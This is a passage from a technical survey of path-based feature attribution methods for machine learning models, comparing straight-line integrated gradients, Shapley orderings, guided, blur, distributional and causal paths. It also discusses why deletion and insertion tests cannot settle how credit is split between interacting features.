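Trained models usually contain interactions, so their attributions depend on the path, and experiments can measure how much. The most informative experiments keep the model, the reference input and the explained input fixed and change only the path. Many published comparisons also change the reference input or the function that the method integrates, so their results do not isolate the effect of the path.

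### Two clusters of points

Ward and colleagues compared the straight line with the average over orderings on a classification problem with two features. They drew 300 points from each of two Gaussian clouds, centred on (0, 0) and (1, 1) and stretched along the diagonal, and trained an ensemble of extremely randomised trees on the 600 points. They then explained the model's output at 20 points of the second class on the line $x_1=x_2$. To give the model some information about the rest of the plane, they retrained it with 25, 100 and then 200 extra points spread uniformly in the background. The reference inputs were always the original 600 points, so at each stage the two methods differ only in the path, but the model changes from one stage to the next.

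Without background points, both methods gave the two features nearly equal credit. With 25 background points, the average over orderings began to favour $x_1$, and the straight line did too, but less. With 100, the average over orderings gave $x_1$ more than twice the credit of $x_2$ at some of the explained points, and with 200 as much as six times. The straight-line attributions changed little. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to the orderings passing through the corners near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the model has few data. They recommend the straight line when there is no better basis for choosing a path.

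The formula that generated the classes supports a different reading. The probability of the second class is

$$P = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(8\,\big[x_1 + x_2 - 1 + (4x_1-2)^{11}\big]\Big).$$

Near $x_1=1/2$ the eleventh power is negligible, and the class depends on the sum of the features. Inside the unit square, when $x_1$ is below about 0.28 or above about 0.72, the eleventh power dominates and $x_1$ alone decides. The probability is therefore almost exactly 1 at (1, 0) and almost exactly 0 at (0, 1). From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the true probability has these attributions:

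| Path | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Straight line | 0.50 | 0.50 |

So if the model had learned the true probability perfectly, averaging over orderings would give $x_1$ all the credit between these two points. The equal split without background points was furthest from this result, and each retraining brought the attributions closer to it.

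We can estimate how much of the true function the model had learned. Suppose its output is 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 1), $p$ at (1, 0) and $q$ at (0, 1). The average over orderings then gives the features credit in the ratio

$$\frac{1+p-q}{1-p+q}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model treats the two corners alike. A ratio of 6 requires $p-q$ to be about 0.71, and the true value is 1. The experiment averages over many reference inputs, so this calculation is only a rough guide. The ratio also exaggerates the shift, because when it rises from 1 to 6, the share of $x_1$ rises only from 50% to 86%.

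The experiment shows that the orderings depend on the model's outputs far from the data. If those outputs are arbitrary, the attributions are too. Measuring this risk would require keeping the number of background points fixed, drawing them many times, retraining each time and comparing how much the attributions vary. Ward and colleagues expect the orderings to vary more, but they show only one draw for each number of points. Their setup also favours the straight line, since both clouds and all the explained points lie along the diagonal. If the data followed a curve, the straight line would also leave the data.

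All three authors worked at Zest AI, which developed the straight-line method for trees used in this experiment, and they co-wrote the paper that introduced it. This is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't invalidate the results.

### Fitted neural networks

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), a team at the bank Wells Fargo, made the opposite recommendation in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*. They generated 10,000 samples from each of two known functions, with each feature drawn uniformly between −1 and 2, then added noise and fitted ReLU networks to the samples. They explained 100 inputs with both methods, using the same network and the same reference input, with every feature at 0.5, so only the path differed.

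The first function is additive:

$$\max(0,x_1) + x_2^3 + e^{-2x_3} + \frac{1}{1+|x_4|} + \sqrt{|x_5|}.$$

The two methods agree exactly on this function but not on the fitted network, which had acquired some interactions in training. Feng and colleagues show the differences only as histograms and call them "not substantial". The differences were about the same size for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, smaller for $x_5$ and much smaller for $x_4$. This may only reflect the scale of the effects, since $x_4$ can change the function by at most 0.67, $x_5$ by 1.41 and $x_2$ by 9. Without the sizes of the attributions, we can't tell which features had the largest relative differences.

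The second function contains the interactions $x_1x_2$, $0.5\,x_3x_4^2$, $2\max(x_5,x_6)$ and $1.5\,|x_7+x_8|$, plus the sum of all eight features. The straight-line path and the average over orderings give the same attributions for $x_1x_2$. For $0.5\,x_3x_4^2$ they differ by $\Delta_3\Delta_4^2/12$, where $\Delta_i$ is the change in feature $i$. This difference is at most 0.28 in the experiment. The term $2\max(x_5,x_6)$ can produce a much larger difference. If $x_5$ rises from 0.5 to 2 and $x_6$ rises from 0.5 to 1.9, the term rises by 3. The straight line attributes all of this to $x_5$, while the average over orderings attributes 1.6 to $x_5$ and 1.4 to $x_6$.

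Feng and colleagues conclude that the differences are "not excessively big" and recommend the average over orderings because it also works for trees. They are not neutral, as two of them had already co-written a proposal to explain refused loans with the same method. They found that fitting a network did not make the differences substantially larger than they were for the true function. In the example with the maximum, however, the choice of path moves nearly half the credit for the term, so the differences are not small for every input.

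### Irregularities beside the path

Interactions that cover only a small region can also affect how attribution is split between features. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, moved a small bump in a two-feature function around the origin and recorded the attributions at (1, 1). The straight-line attributions changed considerably when the bump crossed the line from the reference input to (1, 1), even though it stayed far from (1, 1) itself.

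We can calculate the size of this effect for a Gaussian bump of height $h$ and standard deviation $w$. Suppose it lies well between (0, 0) and (1, 1), with its centre at a distance $d$ to one side of the line. The bump does not change the output at either end, so it adds nothing to the total. But it increases one feature's attribution by

$$h\,\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{2}\;\frac{d}{w}\;e^{-d^2/2w^2}$$

and reduces the other's by the same amount. The largest possible shift is about $0.76h$, when $d=w$. It does not depend on the width, so a very narrow bump can move as much credit as a wide one if the line passes at the right distance.

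A bump affects the attributions on ordering paths only if it covers a corner of the box.

### Guided Integrated Gradients

In image classifiers, a great deal of the gradient points across the straight line. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, found that the gradient could be an order of magnitude larger than the output's rate of change along the path. The sideways part does not affect the total, but it still gives some pixels positive credit and others negative credit. Kapishnikov and colleagues regard this as noise and would like to find the path with the smallest total of absolute credit,

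$$\sum_i\int_0^1\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\right|dt .$$

Finding it would require the gradient at every possible image, so they use a step-by-step rule instead. At each step, the program calculates the gradient at the current image. It then selects the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute partial derivatives and moves only those towards their final values. Pixels to which the output is currently sensitive are therefore left until later. The path is monotone and takes about as much calculation as the straight line, but its steps can't run in parallel because each depends on the one before.

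This rule can strongly affect how credit is split between two features when the function is their product, $x_1x_2$. Suppose we go from (0, 0.01) to (1, 1), moving only the feature with the smaller slope. At the start the slope is 0.01 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ moves first and $x_1$ gets all the credit. If we start from (0.01, 0) instead, $x_2$ gets all the credit. The straight line gives each feature about half in both cases. The criterion behind the rule doesn't justify such an extreme split, because the total absolute credit here is the same on every monotone path.

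The rule also violates linearity. If we add $5x_2$ to the model and start from (0, 0.01) again, $x_2$ now has the larger slope, so the rule changes $x_1$ first. The attribution of $x_1$ drops from 1 to 0.01, although the added term doesn't contain $x_1$. This problem doesn't arise in an additive model, because the attributions are the same for every path, even though the rule still uses the model to choose one.

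The main experiment keeps the classifier, the images and the black reference image fixed, so it isolates the path. The score measures how well the attributions separate the pixels that people marked as relevant from the rest (1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance):

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retina images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided path | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
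| Guided path, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |

The guided path scored higher on photographs but much lower on a set of only 165 retina images. Anchors solve this problem by forcing the path back to the straight line at regular intervals. For $x_1x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a monotone path with 20 anchors can move each feature's share by at most 1/42 from the straight line's 1/2. Yet the 20-anchor version keeps most of the improvement on ImageNet. The guided path may therefore help mainly by avoiding small irregularities near the line rather than by dividing broad interactions differently, but this is a guess because the score is not proportional to the attributions.

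The edge detector in the last row marks pixels that differ from their neighbours and does not use the classifier, yet it beat the straight line on Open Images. A method can therefore score well without reflecting what the model does.

The ranking also depends on the score and the reference image. Kapishnikov and colleagues used a second score, which measures how quickly the classifier becomes confident when shown only the highlighted regions. With black and white reference images on Open Images, the guided path without anchors did better than the straight line on the first score (0.625 to 0.572) but worse on the second (0.634 to 0.694). With two random reference images, it led on the first score by only 0.607 to 0.600.

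Another of their tests comes close to measuring Cheng's triangle curl in trained networks, although they interpret it differently. They followed a loop from an image through two random points and back, and added up each feature's attributions along it. Over 10,000 loops on 200 images, the mean squared sum with straight segments was between $3.8\times10^{-7}$ and $6.7\times10^{-7}$ for three classifiers, or a typical size of 0.0006 to 0.0008. For comparison, if a score of 1 were divided equally among the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each would get about 0.000007.

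A single loop can give nonzero attributions whenever features interact, as laps around the unit square do for the product of two features. Kapishnikov and colleagues still treat every nonzero result as an error, because each loop cancels against the same loop in the opposite direction. The guided path's squared results were 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller, but this doesn't show that its split is more accurate, since any method with smaller attributions would do better on this test.

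### Blur Integrated Gradients

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. At each moment, a pixel changes in proportion to the Laplacian, which compares it with its surroundings, and its credit is this change times its partial derivative. The path need not be monotone. For example, a black pixel in the middle of a white ring can start dark grey, become lighter as the ring forms around it, and then turn black.

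The argument for this path is that blurring should remove features from an image without adding any. Xu and colleagues formalize this by requiring that more blur not make a bright spot brighter or a dark spot darker. The Gaussian is the only blurring kernel that meets this requirement and also satisfies some regularity conditions. A path from random noise can create spots that were in neither the photograph nor the object, and the classifier may react to them.

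The path also shows the level of detail at which the classifier recognises an object. For a steel arch bridge, most of the credit came while the standard deviation of the blur fell from 6 to 3. For a Maltese dog, most of it came between 3 and 0, probably because telling dog breeds apart requires fine detail.

To test whether the intermediate images were more natural, Xu and colleagues took 50 images from each of 100 classes and recorded the last wrong label the classifier gave on each path before it gave the right one. The distance between the wrong and right labels in a tree of concepts averaged 8.59 on the blur path and 9.17 on the straight line from random noise. The difference was barely significant, with a test statistic of 1.674 against a threshold of 1.660.

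The scores for finding marked objects differed little. On 9,684 ImageNet images, the blur path scored 0.738, compared with 0.710 for the straight line from a black image and 0.729 when averaging over a black and a white image. On 141 retina images, it scored 0.831, compared with 0.828 for the straight line from a black image. These comparisons change the reference input as well as the path, and averaging over black and white reference images gives most of the improvement on ImageNet.

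### Paths through distributions

In a more recent comparison, Murphy and Shrestha tested their own method, Reveal-IG, on 1,000 ImageNet images with two classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Reveal-IG follows a path through probability distributions instead of single images. At the start of the path, every pixel value is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in normalised units. The mean then moves to the pixel's actual value, and the standard deviation falls to 0.25. A pixel's attribution is its share of the change in the model's expected output, including the change due to falling uncertainty.

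This changes the function as well as the path. For $x_1^2x_2$ explained at (1, 1), the expected output rises from 0 to $1+0.25^2 = 1.0625$, so the attributions sum to 1.0625 instead of the model's output of 1. For a multilinear function, the noise makes no difference, by the same reasoning as for random switching times, so Reveal-IG gives the same attributions as the straight line from zero if all the means move in proportion.

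The table gives the results for ResNet-50. The first two columns measure how quickly the output rises when the highest-ranked pixels are restored to a blurred image, minus how slowly it falls when they are removed. The third column is the share of positive attribution that lies on the object. The fourth measures how well the summed attributions of random groups of pixels predict the change in output when those groups are removed.

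| Method | Ranked by size | Ranked by positive credit | Credit on object | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.518 | 0.020 |
| Guided path | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.579 | 0.036 |
| Blur path | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.566 | 0.003 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.596 | 0.080 |

The blur path has the best result in the first column and the worst in the last. Reveal-IG does clearly better where the sign of the attributions matters, but we can't tell how much of this is due to its path. Reveal-IG also smooths the model, ends at a noisy version of the image and takes about seven times as long as the straight line.

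Murphy and Shrestha also recorded where along the path the credit accumulates. On the straight, guided and blur paths, most of it comes early, while the image is still far from the one being explained. This fits the earlier brightness test, in which the classifier's score soon levelled off. On the Reveal-IG path, most of the credit comes late.

Their experiments on tables provide a different kind of evidence on stability from Ward and colleagues' experiment. On three regression datasets with ReLU networks, they shifted each input slightly and recorded the largest relative change in its attributions:

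| Dataset | Straight line | Kernel SHAP | Reveal-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 6.4 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| California housing | 13.9 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Wine quality | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Kernel SHAP, which is built on orderings, was more stable here than the straight line. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the path, and it measures sensitivity to the input rather than to the training data. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the straight line is generally more stable.

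### Paths that follow the data

Both standard paths can pass through inputs that never occur. A photograph at half brightness is still a plausible photograph, but an applicant halfway between two others may have 1.5 children. Ward and colleagues suggest building the path from small, likely steps, by choosing the sequence of inputs with the largest value of

$$\prod_k P(x_{k+1}\mid x_k),$$

where features with equal starting and final values stay fixed. If steps in all directions are equally likely, this gives the straight line. Ward and colleagues don't test the idea. Zhang and colleagues' method, which follows a trained image generator, is a practical version of the same approach.

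The case for such paths is that a model's outputs are only trustworthy near its training data. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the model without background points had no information about the corners, yet its outputs there determined the average over orderings. A path that stayed within the two clouds and the region between them would not have used those outputs.

The main objection is that the attributions then also depend on a model of the data. Suppose the data follow the curve $x_2=x_1^2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For the product, this path gives $x_1$ a share of 1/3. If the data model wrongly estimates the exponent as 1.5, the share becomes 0.40, although the predictive model is the same. Two lenders who use the same scoring model for different groups of customers could also give the same applicant different explanations. This dependence is a disadvantage for an auditor examining the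 scoring formula itself, but an analyst may want an explanation that refers to changes real customers could make.

Requiring a path to follow the data can still leave more than one choice. On the square ring from earlier, both routes around the hole stay on the data. A small change in the estimated probabilities can therefore switch the most likely path from one route to the other, which reverses the attributions.

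A path through the data still gives no credit to a feature that the model ignores, because that feature's partial derivative is zero. The conditional version of the Shapley value also avoids unlikely combinations of feature values, but it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Sarpong and Commey point out that it also requires estimating conditional expectations in many dimensions.

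### Causal Integrated Gradients

Causal Integrated Gradients, a method by Michiels and colleagues, requires a graph of which features influence which others. It uses the same inputs as the straight-line path but passes part of each feature's credit back to the feature's causes. It trains a simple model to predict each feature from its direct causes. The predicted part of a feature's change counts as an indirect effect of those causes, and only the rest counts as the feature's own effect.

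Suppose a model's output is just $x_2$, and in the causal graph $x_1$ causes $x_2$, with the value of $x_1$ as the best prediction of $x_2$. From (0, 0) to (2, 3), the output rises by 3. Causal Integrated Gradients attributes 2 of this to $x_1$, the amount predicted from $x_1$, and the remaining 1 to $x_2$. Because the model is additive, every path between the two inputs gives (0, 3). Causal Integrated Gradients is therefore not a path method in the ordinary sense, even though its inputs lie on a straight line. It satisfies completeness but violates the dummy axiom, because the model ignores $x_1$. Michiels and colleagues intend this because they aim to find causes in the data.

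Their first experiment used simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features and a linear model. For features not caused by other features, the method's ranking agreed almost perfectly with the true causal effects, while integrated gradients did considerably worse. All ordinary paths give the same attributions for a linear model, so the improvement comes entirely from passing credit back through the graph.

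They also trained a network on data from real blood cells to predict whether each cell had received interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response. The correct causal graph for these cells is unknown, so they used a published database of gene regulation instead. Their method ranked the regulating genes that respond to the treatment higher than integrated gradients did, with enrichment scores two to three times as large. Integrated gradients did better at finding the genes whose activity changed most. Removing or reversing links in the graph made their method worse, but adding false links had little effect.

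### Why deletion scores can't settle the split

A deletion test removes features in order of their attributions and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test restores them in the same order and records how quickly the output rises. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, and restoring only one leaves it at 0. The results are the same whether the attributions are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1/2, 1/2), so the tests can't show which split is correct.

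These tests use only the ranking of the features, so they also can't distinguish attributions of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.51, 0.49). For the lender's score, the straight line and the average over orderings split the credit differently, but both rank income ahead of debts, so the tests give both the same result.

Interactions between features can also prevent attributions from perfectly passing a test that compares their actual sizes with the effects of removal. In the product, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 1, as does removing $x_2$ or removing both. No two attributions can match all three results, since $1+1\neq1$. For an additive model, every path method passes such a test perfectly if removing a feature means returning it to its value in the reference input. The low values in the last column of the ResNet-50 table are therefore unsurprising for a classifier with strong interactions, although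 using a different reference image may also contribute.

We could still look for the attributions with the smallest error, but the result depends on how we define the error. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1), with reference input (0, 0), removing either feature lowers the output by 1. If the attributions have to sum to 1, the squared error for the two removals is lowest at (1/2, 1/2), where it is 1/2, compared with 5/9 for the straight line's (2/3, 1/3). The average over orderings does better on this test because both use only the corners of the box. Sarpong and Commey note that a certain weighted linear regression gives exactly the Shapley value, so the Shapley value would be correct by definition in a removal test with those weights. Similarly, the straight line would do better on a test that measured the effects of small, proportional changes.

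The replacement value also matters. In Murphy and Shrestha's image tests, removed pixels take their values from a blurred image, which is close to how the blur path starts. The straight-line path explains the difference from a constant reference image, so the test measures a different change from the one that path explains. Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge a similar problem in their experiments on tabular data, where removal tests favour methods that also replace features. Deletion also creates unnatural inputs, which may cause part of the drop in the output.

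The same attributions can score well on one test and poorly on another. On the California housing data, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had the highest score for finding features whose removal changes the prediction, a test that ignores the signs of the attributions. But on a test of whether positive attributions raise the prediction and negative ones lower it, SmoothGrad scored −0.39, compared with 2.23 for the straight-line path.

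Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that the question of which of two methods is correct is usually "ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which axioms we prefer.
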